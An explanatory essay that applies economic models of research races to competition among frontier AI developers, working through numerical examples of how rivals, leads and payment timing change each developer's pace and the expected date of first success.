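# Racing between AI developers: what models of research races say about the incentive to speed up

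## What a race model contains

A research race is a contest in which developers spend on research and the first to finish gets most or all of the reward. Economists have modeled such races mathematically since 1979, at first mostly to study competition for patents. More recently they have applied the same tools to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. They mostly study whether having a rival makes a developer go faster, and whether the answer depends on who is ahead.

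Intuition does not settle whether a gap between competitors makes them speed up or slow down. An AI company that learns a competitor is half a year ahead may lose heart, since second place could be worth nothing, or it may try harder, since nothing else will get it back into contention. The leader may relax because it has room to, or press on until nobody can catch it. Rasmusen (1989), in *A Theory of Rivalry*, called this the "Avis question", after the car-rental firm that advertised itself as the number two that tries harder. He left the paper unpublished because too many similar ones were appearing. In it, he warned that so many influences act on leader and follower that an answer from one model is worth little by itself. A model can, however, isolate one influence and show how it works.

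### The parts of a model

Every race model needs a set of players. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms in *Racing to Ruin* and say the firms could also stand for countries such as the United States and China. Gan (2026) models three AI companies in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Deciding who counts as a player takes judgment. For example, one of the six companies that signed the White House's voluntary AI safety accord in September 2026 was Nvidia, which makes chips.

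The prize is what the winner gains over the loser, so it depends on what the loser gets. In the simple race that Osborne (2004) uses for teaching in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, the loser gets nothing and loses whatever it spent. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the race to human-level AI in nearly the same way, leaving little for late arrivals. In other models, developers earn money throughout the race. Fudenberg and Koh give each firm a stream of profit that rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's, and there is no final payout. Anthropic's business currently looks more like a stream. It took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, and more than 80% of a recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old,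 according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. A company in that position could presumably lose a lot if it stopped improving its models for a year, even if no rival had won the race.

Effort is the rate at which a developer spends on progress. In *Dynamic R&D Competition*, Grossman and Shapiro (1985) let each firm choose its speed. The cost rises more and more steeply with speed, because good ideas and talented researchers are scarce, and each firm also pays a fixed cost to stay in the race. For an AI developer, the main input is compute (chips, data centres and electricity). Gan measures effort as the share of compute used to make models more capable rather than to serve customers or do safety research. Hindustan Times puts one of Anthropic's compute deals at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running.

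More effort does not always bring proportionally more progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that by mid-August AI agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday in the company's research organisation, but OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind such figures. Effort can also shift from one project to another. When new security rules cut the compute going to experiments on OpenAI's Astra models by 59% in a week, increased work on other models offset about 85% of the drop.

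Because research is uncertain, more effort brings the next success sooner only on average. Modellers express this with a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. With a constant hazard rate *h*, the chance that the event has happened by time *t* is 1 − e^(−*ht*), and the average wait is 1/*h*. A hazard rate of 1% a month therefore gives about an 11% chance over a year, not 12%, because later months count only if the event has not already happened. OpenAI published a report stating its goal of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028, eighteen months later. If its hazard rate of success were one in eighteen per month, the average wait would be eighteen months, but the chance of succeeding by the deadline would be only 63%. A hazard rate can describe either a breakthrough or a catastrophe, and models of AI races often include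 both.

Discounting is the preference for money now over money later. Gan assumes a rate of 0.25% a month, which makes a prize of 100 collected in eighteen months worth about 96 today. Even a developer with no rivals has this reason to hurry, so a modeller has to separate it from the incentive that rivals add.

Grossman and Shapiro show how these pieces fit together when two firms are each one success away from winning. Think of a place in the race as an asset worth *V*. Each month it costs *c* to hold. With chance *p* the firm succeeds and exchanges *V* for the prize *W*, and with chance *q* the rival succeeds and *V* drops to zero. With a discount rate *r*, the asset's return has to satisfy *rV* = −*c* + *p*(*W* − *V*) − *qV*, which rearranges to:

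*V* = (*pW* − *c*) / (*r* + *p* + *q*)

If two firms race for a prize of 100, each with a monthly cost of 2, a monthly discount rate of 0.25% and a 5% chance of success each month, a place in the race is worth about 29 to each firm. Without a rival, it would be worth about 57. The rival roughly halves the value of being in the race, but this does not determine whether the firm will spend more or less. That depends on how much the firm would gain from a little extra effort, which is a separate calculation.

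The state of the race is each developer's position at a given moment. In Grossman and Shapiro's two-stage race, neither, one or both firms may have finished the first stage. The leader has fewer steps left than the follower. In a memoryless race, past research does not change today's chance of success, so there is no state and nobody can be ahead. OpenAI described its own position in September 2026, when it announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By its own account, it had completed one step and still had to build the automated researcher.

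What rivals can observe also matters. In Grossman and Shapiro's model, firms see each other's progress immediately, though the two economists concede that delays would be more realistic. Fudenberg and Koh study what happens when firms learn late that a rival has stopped. In AI, a company can reveal a lot unintentionally. OpenAI kept quiet about the methods behind o1, its first "reasoning" model, but *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) points out that the release itself proved that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later.

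Seeing a rival's progress helps a developer only if it can respond. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and colleagues, 1983) distinguishes firms that commit to a spending path in advance from firms that adjust as the race unfolds. AI developers probably do both. Anthropic's spending agreement with Amazon runs until 2036, but the company can change how it divides its compute much sooner.

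### Reasoning back from the finish

The modeller then looks for an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies in which no developer gains by changing its own at any point the race could reach. Because this must hold at every such point, a developer cannot deter a rival by threatening to spend heavily unless it would be better off carrying out the threat when the time came.

The usual way to solve a race model is to work backwards from the finish. In Osborne's race, two players take turns. On each turn a player can stay put for free, take one step at a cost of 1, or take two steps at a cost of 4. The first to finish wins a prize worth between 6 and 7. If A and B are each one step from the finish and it is A's turn, A pays 1 and wins. If A instead needs two steps and B still needs one, B will win on the next turn unless A finishes now. A therefore takes two steps, since the prize is worth more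 than the cost of 4. Each solved position helps to solve the ones further from the finish, all the way back to the start.

This reasoning leaves out money already spent. Suppose A has spent 4 on a double step, B has unexpectedly done the same, and A needs one more double step to win. Taking it would bring A's total spending to 8, for a prize worth less than 7. A should still take it, because it would then lose between 1 and 2 overall instead of 4. Similar reasoning applies to the $417 billion or more that Anthropic has committed to pay for chips and servers. TechCentral.ie reports that the payments are due whatever happens to the business. If so, they are not in themselves a reason to speed up or slow down.

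The method works without a final date. Grossman and Shapiro's race can last any length of time, but it has a most advanced state, in which both firms are one success from the prize, and they start their analysis there.

### What "faster" can mean

The claim that competition speeds up AI can mean that each developer works harder or that the first success comes earlier, and one can be true without the other. If developers' chances are independent, their hazard rates (the chance of succeeding per month, given no success so far) add up. A lone developer with a hazard rate of 5% a month takes 20 months on average. If a rival enters and both ease off to 4%, the combined rate is 8%, and the first success comes after 12.5 months on average, even though each developer has slowed down.

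Judging whether that date is *too* early requires a standard of comparison. One standard is the joint interest of the developers. Gan compares companies that race with companies under a common rule, which sets the same research share for all of them to maximise their combined payoff. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic seem to have something like this in mind when they say they would favour slowing down if everyone else did.

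Gan's common rule leaves out what customers gain and any losses to people outside the companies, both of which matter to society. If most of the prize is business taken from a rival, the winner gains far more than society does. Society may gain far more than the winner if customers get much more from the technology than they pay for it. A race can therefore be too fast for the developers but too slow for their customers. If a catastrophe is possible, a pace that is about right for the developers can be far too fast for everybody else.

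### Where the finishing line might be

A patent race finishes when a patent office grants the patent, but it is much less clear what would mark the finish of a race between AI developers.

One possible finish line is automated AI research. Fortune (2026) describes the automated researcher OpenAI wants as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. The argument for putting the line here is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, so the first developer to get there might pull ahead of the others. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share-sale prospectus, reads "closing the loop" in this sense as Anthropic's core business plan, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Gan puts the finish line later. In that model, the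 race starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

Another candidate is artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) gives OpenAI's definition as AI that outperforms humans across most economically valuable work. For several years, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the wording changed. At one point the test was reportedly whether OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. In October 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. Six months later Microsoft (2026) described a new agreement under which OpenAI's payments continue through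 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Willison concluded that the clause was dead. Two companies with billions at stake tried to define AGI and then dropped the clause, which is some evidence that the line is hard to draw, though they may have had other commercial reasons.

The last candidate is a lasting commercial lead, which is a position rivals cannot undo rather than an event. Recent experience counts against it. TechCentral.ie reports that no paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has stayed on top for long, and that open models, which anyone can download, trail by about four months on average. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) described the contest between the United States and China as having "no clear prize or finish line". Arbel and Tokson also doubt that a lead would last, because AI knowledge leaks quickly and customers switch easily. They accept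 that self-improvement could in principle produce a durable lead, but expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let competitors catch up.

Much of this disagreement depends on how long a lag is compared with the final stretch of the race. A four-month lag matters little when progress is steady. But in the scenario Gan uses, the race takes eighteen months, and half of the capability gain comes in the last three. A company four months behind on the same path would not have reached the halfway point when the leader finished. Research speed is only one of many factors that determine whether the leader could then turn its lead into a decisive advantage, which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats as a key issue.

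Without a finish line, a modeller can't count the steps a firm has left and may have no point from which to reason backward. Fudenberg and Koh get around this by letting each firm decide when to stop for good. Rasmusen explains what can go wrong in a rivalry that never ends. If the players care enough about the future, they can hold each other to almost any pattern of behaviour by threatening a long spell of very high effort against whoever departs from it. Either a gentle pace or a flat-out race could then be an equilibrium.

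## 1979 to 1985: races without a leader, and races that a small lead decides

The earliest models of research races were memoryless, meaning that past work did not affect the chance of success, so nobody could be ahead. Within a few years economists had also built models in which a head start of a single day could decide the race. A rival affects a developer's speed very differently in the two kinds of model.

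### A race nobody can lead

In *Market Structure and Innovation*, Loury (1979) considered several identical firms pursuing one invention, with the whole prize going to the first to succeed. Each firm invests once, at the start, and this gives it a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of succeeding in the next moment, if it hasn't yet succeeded, never changes. To see what this implies, suppose the invention takes an unknown amount of knowledge, and the chance that it takes more than *z* units is e^(−*z*). If a firm has accumulated ten units without success, the chance that it needs more than *z* further units is e^(−(10+*z*)) / e^(−10) = e^(−*z*), so it is no closer to the invention than a firm that has just started. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, a doctoral thesis that compares models of this kind, concluded that they are "not really models of races at all".

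They do isolate what a rival does to the incentive to hurry. Take a prize of 1 and a discount rate of 10% a year. A developer runs at a hazard rate of *u* and pays *u*²/2 a year for as long as the race lasts, so doubling its speed quadruples the yearly bill. By the same asset reasoning that Grossman and Shapiro used, a lone developer's place in this race is worth:

*V* = (*u* − *u*²/2) / (0.1 + *u*)

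A little extra speed costs *u* per unit, the slope of *u*²/2. It also raises the chance of winning immediately, and a developer that wins collects 1 but gives up its place in the race, worth *V*. The gain per unit of speed is therefore 1 − *V*, and the best speed is where cost and gain are equal, *u* = 1 − *V*. Putting that into the formula gives *u*² + 0.2*u* − 0.2 = 0, so *u* is about 0.358.

With an identical rival, the bottom of the fraction becomes 0.1 + 2*u*, because either firm's success ends the race. Each firm still sets *u* = 1 − *V*, which gives 1.5*u*² − 0.9*u* − 0.1 = 0 and a speed of about 0.696.

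The second case adds a laboratory as well as an owner, so comparing those two speeds doesn't isolate the effect of the second owner. The better comparison is with one owner who runs both laboratories and doesn't care which wins. The joint value is then (2*u* − *u*²) / (0.1 + 2*u*), and the best speed is again 1 minus that value, or only 0.270 for each laboratory.

| | Hazard rate of each lab | Expected years to first success | Total value to the owners |
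|---|---|---|---|
| One lab | 0.358 | 2.79 | 0.64 |
| Two labs, one owner | 0.270 | 1.85 | 0.73 |
| Two rival labs | 0.696 | 0.72 | 0.61 |

The second laboratory by itself brings the expected date forward by 0.94 years, because costs rise steeply with speed and two labs at a moderate pace are cheaper than one at a fast pace. Rivalry then brings it forward by another 1.13 years. Measuring in years understates the effect of rivalry, since the second lab has already shortened the wait and left less time to save. The second lab raises the combined hazard rate by about half, and rivalry then multiplies it by 2.6.

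The rule *u* = 1 − *V* explains this. A lone developer that fails this month still has a position worth 0.64, so winning immediately would gain it only 0.36. With a rival, that position is worth only 0.30, because the rival may end the race at any moment. Winning immediately would then gain the developer 0.70, even though the prize is the same size.

The two owners end up with 0.61 between them, less than one owner would get from a single lab. Both would gain by agreeing to run at 0.270, but the agreement wouldn't hold without enforcement. If one owner kept to it, the other's best speed would be 0.57. The first owner's best reply to that is 0.67, and they would keep speeding up in response to each other until both settled at 0.70.

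Impatience explains little of the rivals' pace. If the discount rate falls from 10% to 1%, the lone developer slows from 0.36 to 0.13, but the two rivals slow only from 0.70 to 0.67.

Assuming that the two laboratories' luck is independent, as if they were trying unrelated ideas, can overstate how much the second one adds. Two AI companies that train similar models on similar data may well get stuck at the same point, in which case the second adds less. Vickers let the rivals' luck be partly shared and found that as the overlap grows, the number of active competitors falls, while effort rises only under some conditions.

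### When the bill comes

In Loury's model, each firm invests less as the number of firms grows, which is nearly the reverse of the result in the example above. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, a reply that reused Loury's title, traced the difference to when firms pay. Loury's firms pay a lump sum at the start, while Lee and Wilde's pay a running cost until one of them wins, as in the example. Under that second assumption, each firm spends at a higher rate when it has more rivals.

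The same numbers can show both effects. Here *u*²/2 is either a single payment at the start or a yearly bill:

| Number of firms | Speed of each firm, paying up front | Speed of each firm, paying as the race runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.86 |

Each extra rival in a race makes a firm less likely to win, so the firm expects to earn less from extra speed. If the firm pays for that speed up front, the cost doesn't change with the number of rivals, so it buys less. If it pays as it goes, more rivals also lower the expected cost, because the race ends sooner. The firm then has to weigh only the gain from winning now against the current cost of speed. More rivals increase that gain, so the firm buys more speed.

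In the up-front column, speed rises before it falls. Loury's result applies from two firms upward, and adding the first rival can have the opposite effect. If *a* is the rivals' combined hazard rate and *r* the discount rate, a firm that pays up front sets its speed at *u* = (*r* + *a*) / (*r* + *a* + *u*)². More rivalry raises *u* while it is larger than *r* + *a*, and lowers it afterwards. A lone developer has a *u* of 0.40 and an *r* + *a* of only 0.10, so a first rival speeds it up. Without a rival, extra speed only brings forward a prize the developer would get anyway. The first rival adds the risk of losing that prize, while later rivals mostly reduce the developer's chance of winning it. At least with these numbers, the timing of payment therefore matters less than the dispute suggests for a question like "would this company slow down if its only competitor vanished?"

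Vickers also warns that one of the two results concerns total spending and the other the rate of spending. A firm can spend faster and still spend less in total. When a third firm joins two that pay as they go, each firm's yearly spending rises from 0.24 to 0.33, but the race is shorter, so the total that each can expect to spend falls from about 0.17 to 0.13.

AI developers pay in both ways, committing money to data centres years ahead and paying for salaries and electricity month by month. Vickers modelled such a mixture, in which a firm buys laboratories at the outset and pays researchers until someone succeeds. Even with simplified costs, he could not say whether more rivals would raise or lower a firm's spending.

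The two models mostly agree. In both, the first success comes sooner when more firms compete, even if each one invests less. Lee (1978), in *Microeconomic Foundations of Research and Development*, notes that each firm's expected profit falls as others enter. For a given number of firms, each one invests more than is best for the group, since it ignores the losses its success causes the others. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, likewise found that competition in research speeds up innovation, possibly past the point that is best for society. They added that firms may pick projects that are too safe as well as too fast. "Safe" here means technically unadventurous, not free of danger to outsiders.

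In all these models a firm picks its speed once. *A Dynamic Game of R and D* (Reinganum, 1982) instead lets firms adjust their effort continuously, so they could speed up or slow down in response to how much everyone has learned. In equilibrium they ignore the learning. Their effort depends only on the date, and it rises as time passes.

Vickers shows that the rise in effort comes from two technical choices. Reinganum discounted the costs of research but not the prize, so the prize grew relative to the costs over time, and she gave the race a fixed deadline. When Vickers discounted both and extended the deadline to infinity, effort became constant, at exactly the level in Lee and Wilde's model. If a firm learns nothing from yesterday's failure, it faces the same race today and has no reason to change its effort. The ability to adjust effort therefore matters only if past work affects a firm's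 chances of success.

### Giving up to a rival one month ahead

In the first of the three models in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, past research does count. A firm's hazard rate rises with its experience, meaning the time it has spent on research. Each firm pays a fixed cost per month to stay in the race, and a firm that drops out cannot return. Two firms have the same technology, but one starts earlier. The race would be profitable for one firm alone, but if both stayed to the end, each would expect a loss.

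Proposition 1 is that under these conditions there is only one equilibrium, in which the early firm does the research and the late one drops out immediately, however short the head start. Economists call this epsilon-preemption, meaning preemption by a small lead, after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for a tiny quantity.

For example, suppose the prize is 100, research costs each firm 7 a month, there is no discounting, and a firm's hazard rate rises by one percentage point with each month of experience. A lone firm takes 12.5 months on average to succeed, spends about 88 and gains 12. If two firms start together and never quit, the first success comes after 8.9 months on average. By then each firm has spent 62 for an even chance at 100, so it loses 12 on average.

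If one firm has a one-month head start and both stay to the end, the follower still has a 46% chance of winning. But both firms would lose money overall, so one has to leave, and which one leaves depends on who can hold out longer.

Research here is an investment that pays off late, so each firm eventually reaches a point where continuing is worthwhile even against a rival that never quits. The leader reaches it after about 1.8 months of work, and the follower reaches it only when the leader has worked for about 3.3 months. Between those times, the leader will certainly stay and the follower would lose by staying, so the follower would quit. The follower knows this from the start, so it has no reason to spend anything before then. The same argument holds if the lead is one day instead of a month, because the leader still reaches that point first, even though the gap is tiny.

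The follower could win by luck, but it can never become the favourite, because it cannot overtake the leader in experience while the leader keeps working. If the follower could make a binding promise to stay in the race whatever happened, the leader would do better to leave, and the follower would preempt it. The equilibrium concept rules out such promises, just as it rules out empty threats.

A small lead also decides the race only if the two firms can't both profit by staying to the end. If they could, both would stay, and the lead would not make the other firm drop out. Several AI companies sell similar models, which suggests the current market has room for more than one. A race for a decisive military or economic advantage might fit the model better.

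### How a follower gets back into the race

The second model splits the work into two stages, a preliminary invention and then the patentable design, and everyone can see when a firm completes the first. A firm that is behind may get lucky and finish the first stage before its rival, which moves it straight from second place to favourite. This is called leapfrogging in these models.

The simplest version has a constant hazard rate in each stage. Suppose the second stage is the earlier example of a single remaining step, where a place is worth about 57 to a firm alone and 29 to a firm with an equal rival. Suppose the first stage also costs 2 a month for a 5% monthly chance of success. If a firm is still in the first stage when its rival completes it, carrying on gives the firm a 5% monthly chance of a place worth 29. That chance is worth about 1.5 a month, which is less than the cost of 2,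 so the firm quits.

In the first stage, though, both firms compete, because the winner will have the rest of the race to itself and a 5% monthly chance at 57 is worth more than 2. A place at the start is worth about 8 to each firm. If neither firm ever quit, each would lose about 0.8. So this race is also too small for two firms that stay to the end, but they still compete at the start because either can become the favourite.

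Proposition 2 covers the case in which experience counts in the first stage but not in the second, so that a firm can also have a head start. The outcome depends on a threshold, the amount of first-stage experience that would make a firm carry on even after its rival had completed the stage. Depending on costs and chances, the follower may drop out at the beginning, as in the one-stage model, or when the leader's experience reaches the threshold. It may also stay throughout, unless the leader completes the first stage before the follower reaches the threshold.

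A follower's breakthrough is therefore worth most if it comes early. If the follower overtakes the leader before the leader reaches the threshold, the leader quits. After that, the leader has too much experience to quit, and the follower has to keep competing for the prize. Models from 1985 onwards let both firms vary their effort across many uncertain stages.

### Catching up while the leader isn't looking

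In the third model, progress is measured in steps and doesn't depend on luck. In each period a firm takes zero, one or two steps, and two steps cost more than twice as much as one. The firms choose simultaneously, and each learns the other's choice only after the period ends. If both finish in the same period, the firm that has gone further wins, and if they are tied, each has an equal chance of winning.

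Suppose the prize is worth 100, and taking one step in a period costs 5 while taking two costs 12. A firm with no rival and eight steps to go would take one step per period, spend 40 and keep 60. Two firms that are level at the same distance both take two steps every period. They finish together after four periods, and each has spent 48 for an even chance at the prize, so together they have spent 96 to win 100.

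A firm that is two or more steps behind drops out, because it cannot catch up before the leader notices and responds. Suppose instead that the gap is one step, with the leader needing one more step and the follower two. The follower could tie by taking a double step if it knew the leader would stroll, but it would quit if it knew the leader would sprint, and the sprint would then be a waste of money. Both firms therefore randomize. In equilibrium the leader sprints 76% of the time, and the follower quits 86% of the time and otherwise sprints. The follower's expected payoff is zero, and the leader's is 88.

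Raising the prize makes firms compete harder. When the prize is 200, firms that are level will sprint from sixteen steps before the finish, and a leader that is one step from the finish and one step ahead sprints 88% of the time. The firms' extra efforts mostly cancel out, so the extra spending is wasted unless society gains a lot from the earlier finish.

Shortening the delay has the opposite effect. If firms see each other's moves twice as often, and can move only half as far in between, a follower competes only when it is within half a step. As the delay approaches zero, so does the gap that a follower can hope to close, and a small lead is again enough for preemption. In this model, both firms keep working partly because neither knows what the other is currently doing. Delayed information has a different role in the 2026 models, where it concerns whether a rival has stopped.

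### Running as if alone

Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, removed both the luck and the delay. Two players take turns, each sees exactly where the other is, and each can spend as much as it likes on a move. In equilibrium, the winner often behaves as if it were the only player. If the rival affects the winner's pace, it does so only at the beginning.

Osborne's small race is a simplified version of this model, in which a single step costs 1, a double step costs 4, and the prize is worth between 6 and 7. Working backward from the finish to the start shows where the result comes from. When both players are within two steps of the finish, whoever moves first finishes immediately and wins.

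If A is two steps from the finish and B is three, with A to move, A takes a single step. B can take one step or two in response, but it would still be short of the finish, and A would win on the next turn. So B stays put, and A finishes with another single step, for a total cost of 2. The same goes for any position in which A is within two steps of the finish and B is not.

Go back a little further, to where both are three steps away. The player to move takes one step. That puts it two steps out against a rival at three, a position that it wins at leisure, so the rival gives up. If both are four steps away, one step isn't enough, because the rival could then take a double step and claim the winning position for itself. The first player takes a double step instead, and after that it strolls. The whole race follows in the same way:

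| A's steps left | B has 1–2 left | B has 3–4 left | B has 5 left | B has 6 left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | first to move wins | A wins | A wins | A wins |
| 3–4 | B wins | first to move wins | A wins | A wins |
| 5 | B wins | B wins | first to move wins | A wins |
| 6 | B wins | B wins | B wins | first to move wins |

A player more than six steps from the prize doesn't move, because the prize isn't worth the effort of reaching it. When A moves first, there are 36 possible starting positions. A goes faster than a lone player would in only four of them, and only for a single turn.

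The leader can move slowly because it would speed up if its rival kept going. Suppose both players are three steps from the finish and it is A's turn. A expects to spend 3 in all. If B took a step instead of giving up, A would respond with a double step, bringing its total to 5. But if A's backers will fund only 3, A can't respond that way, so B can win by continuing and A does better not to start. The extra money decides the race even though A would never have spent it, so a company's actual spending can be a poor guide to how much its finances matter.

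Harris and Vickers prove that the same pattern holds when players can move any distance and differ from one another. "Trigger zones", where the first mover jumps to safety, lie along the diagonal. On either side, there are "safety zones", where one player is far enough ahead to ignore the other. As the time between moves shortens, the trigger zones generally shrink to a line, so there is no effective rivalry from almost any starting point.

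Whether a player is far enough ahead to make its rival give up depends on how close each is to the finish, how much each wants the prize, how patient each is and how good each is at research. Vickers works out a case in which speed rises less than in proportion to spending. If speed is proportional to the square root of spending and the players are equally patient, a player that values the prize four times as highly as its rival can start almost twice as far from the finish and still make the rival give up. Outsiders who rank AI developers by their latest models could therefore misjudge which one is the favourite.

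Vickers also considers a player that only wants to stop someone else from getting the prize. His example is an established monopolist facing a newcomer who needs a patent to enter the market. If the monopolist is close enough to the finish, neither does any research. The newcomer knows the monopolist would beat it to the patent, and the monopolist has no need to invest when nobody is competing. The invention may never be made, even though the newcomer would have found it worth making if it had no rival. In this model, a purely defensive motive can halt research, which is relevant when a developer says it is racing only to keep a worse actor from winning.

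These results all assume that players know each other's costs, finances and ambitions. Osborne suggests that without this knowledge two players might both keep racing, at least until one had seen enough to lose hope. Vickers accepts that assuming full information makes his results stark, and says that a model without that assumption looked out of reach at the time.

The effect of a developer revealing how far it had got would depend on the kind of race. In a memoryless race, both developers would continue at the pace that rivalry had set until one of them succeeded. In a race where experience counts and nobody can leapfrog, the news could make the follower drop out, and the leader would then carry on as if it had never had a rival. In the experience example, that raises the expected time to the first success from under nine months to more than twelve.

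## 1985 to 1987: step races in which progress is uncertain

In a memoryless race no firm can be ahead, while in the preemption models a small lead can end the contest at once. Grossman and Shapiro's model, which circulated in a 1985 paper and appeared in the *Economic Journal* in 1987, falls between these cases. It splits the work into two steps and makes the time to complete each one random, so a follower that keeps going always has some chance of catching up. The staged race in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* had tightly restricted how far a firm could vary its effort, while Harris and Vickers' 1985 race let firms choose any effort but left out randomness. Grossman and Shapiro's firms face uncertain progress and can also speed up or slow down whenever their position changes. The leader works harder than the follower, so leads tend to grow, a pattern economists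 call increasing dominance.

### Four places in a two-step race

Two identical firms must each complete two equally difficult steps, and the first to complete both takes the whole prize. The firms may be level with two steps left, level with one step left, or one step apart. When they are one step apart, the leader and the follower are in different positions, so there are four values to find.

Each value follows the asset rule from the one-step race. Effort *u* again costs *u*²/2 a year, so a firm's best level of effort equals its gain from completing the step.

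This example uses the one-step race's prize of 1 and discount rate of 10% a year, with no fixed cost. *S* is the value to a firm of being at the start, *L* of leading, *F* of following, and *T* of being tied with one step left. The solution works backward from the end of the race.

When the two firms are **tied with one step left**, they are in the same one-step race as before, in which each firm works at 0.696. So *T* = 1 − 0.696 = 0.304.

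**One step apart.** The leader works at *x* and the follower at *y*. If the leader succeeds it collects 1. If the follower succeeds, both firms move to places worth *T*:

0.1*L* = *x*(1 − *L*) − *y*(*L* − *T*) − *x*²/2, with *x* = 1 − *L*

0.1*F* = *y*(*T* − *F*) − *xF* − *y*²/2, with *y* = *T* − *F*

Putting the effort rules into the value equations leaves two equations in two unknowns:

0.1(1 − *x*) = *x*²/2 − *y*(0.696 − *x*)

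(0.1 + *x*)(0.304 − *y*) = *y*²/2

The two equations hold at *x* = 0.469 and *y* = 0.249, where both sides of the upper equation equal about 0.053 and both sides of the lower one equal about 0.031. So *L* = 0.531 and *F* = 0.055.

**Level with two steps left.** Each firm works at *z*, and whichever succeeds becomes the leader:

0.1*S* = *z*(*L* − *S*) − *z*(*S* − *F*) − *z*²/2, with *z* = *L* − *S*

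This reduces to 1.5*z*² − 0.377*z* − 0.053 = 0, so *z* = 0.352 and *S* = 0.180.

A developer with no rival and one step left makes an effort of 0.358, and its position is worth 0.642, as before. With two steps left, completing the next step takes it to that position, which is worth 0.642 instead of 1, so its effort *v* satisfies *v*² + 0.2*v* − 0.128 = 0, which gives *v* = 0.272.

| Position | Value of the place now | Value after completing the step | Effort (the difference) |
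|---|---|---|---|
| Level, two steps left | 0.180 | 0.531 | 0.352 |
| Leader, one step ahead | 0.531 | 1 | 0.469 |
| Follower, one step behind | 0.055 | 0.304 | 0.249 |
| Level, one step left | 0.304 | 1 | 0.696 |
| Alone, two steps left | 0.370 | 0.642 | 0.272 |
| Alone, one step left | 0.642 | 1 | 0.358 |

The efforts are also hazard rates, so they determine how long the race is expected to last. One developer takes the lead after 1/(0.352 + 0.352) = 1.42 years on average, and the next success comes after another 1/(0.469 + 0.249) = 1.39 years. There is a 35% chance (0.249/0.718) that this success is the follower's, in which case the race continues for another 0.72 years on average. The expected finish is therefore 1.42 + 1.39 + 0.35 × 0.72 = 3.06 years. A lone developer would need 1/0.272 + 1/0.358 = 6.47 years on average.

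As in the one-step race, part of that difference comes from having a second lab. A single owner of both labs would share the result of the first step between them, run each lab at 0.225 and then at 0.270, and finish after 4.08 years on average. By this reckoning, the second lab saves 2.4 years and rivalry saves one more. Rivalry's extra speed leaves the firms worse off, since their starting positions are together worth 0.359, slightly less than a single developer's 0.370.

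### Why the follower slackens and a tie is fastest

A firm that loses the race for the first step cuts its effort from 0.35 to 0.25, because completing the step now gains it less, though the work is no harder. At the start, the step would have given the firm a lead worth 0.53, but now it would only bring the firm level with its rival in an expensive race, a position worth 0.30.

Catching up would also mostly transfer value from the leader to the follower. The follower's position would gain 0.249 in value and the leader's would lose 0.227, for a combined gain of only 0.022. But when the leader succeeds, the race ends and neither firm has to spend any more. This is roughly why Grossman and Shapiro can prove that the leader always works harder in their model, whatever the prize and discount rate, provided that costs rise ever more steeply with speed.

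The leader also holds back. With one step left, it works at 0.47, whereas it would work at 0.70 if the follower were level with it. Its position is already worth 0.53, and the rival needs two successes to beat it, so it gains less from finishing now rather than later. If the follower catches up, the value of the old leader's position drops to 0.30, and it has far more to gain from finishing at once. Both firms then speed up, partly in response to each other. Grossman and Shapiro prove that each firm works hardest when the two are tied at the last step.

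With these efforts, a lead tends to grow. If the two firms always worked equally hard, the leader would win 75% of the time, because it would have an even chance of the next success and, if the follower got it instead, an even chance from the resulting tie. With the efforts above, the leader wins about 83% of the time.

Grossman and Shapiro could not prove in general whether a firm speeds up when it *takes* the lead. The new leader is closer to the prize, which makes an impatient firm work harder even if it has no rival (the lone developer goes from 0.27 to 0.36). But it also faces a weaker rival, which removes some of the pressure. In the example, the first effect is larger, and the leader goes from 0.35 to 0.47.

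A modest fixed cost changes that. Suppose staying in the race costs each firm 0.04 a year on top of its effort, about 13% of its total spending when the firms are tied at the last step. The follower now quits as soon as it falls behind, because catching up would cost more than a tie is worth. Both firms start at 0.45, since the first step now decides who wins the race, and the winner of that step finishes alone at 0.44, slightly slower than it began.

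Grossman and Shapiro simulated the race over a wide range of prizes, fixed costs, discount rates and cost curves. The follower was most likely to quit when fixed costs were high, the prize was small, the discount rate was high or costs rose steeply with speed. If the follower stayed in, the leader usually sped up after getting ahead. The follower did not speed up in any simulation, but they also constructed a case in which it would, with only two speeds available and no discounting. In that case, each firm is willing to go slowly for the whole race as long as the other does, and both start slowly. Once one gets ahead, each goes fast because the other does.

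### Selling, patenting or sharing the first step

The two firms are together worth slightly more if the follower catches up, so the leader might sell the follower the result of the first step. In the example, the sale would lower the leader's value by 0.227 and raise the follower's by 0.249, so any fee between those figures would leave both better off. The remaining race would then take 0.72 years on average instead of 1.64. A leak would have the same effect on speed without the fee, which matters for AI if Arbel and Tokson are right that AI methods leak quickly.

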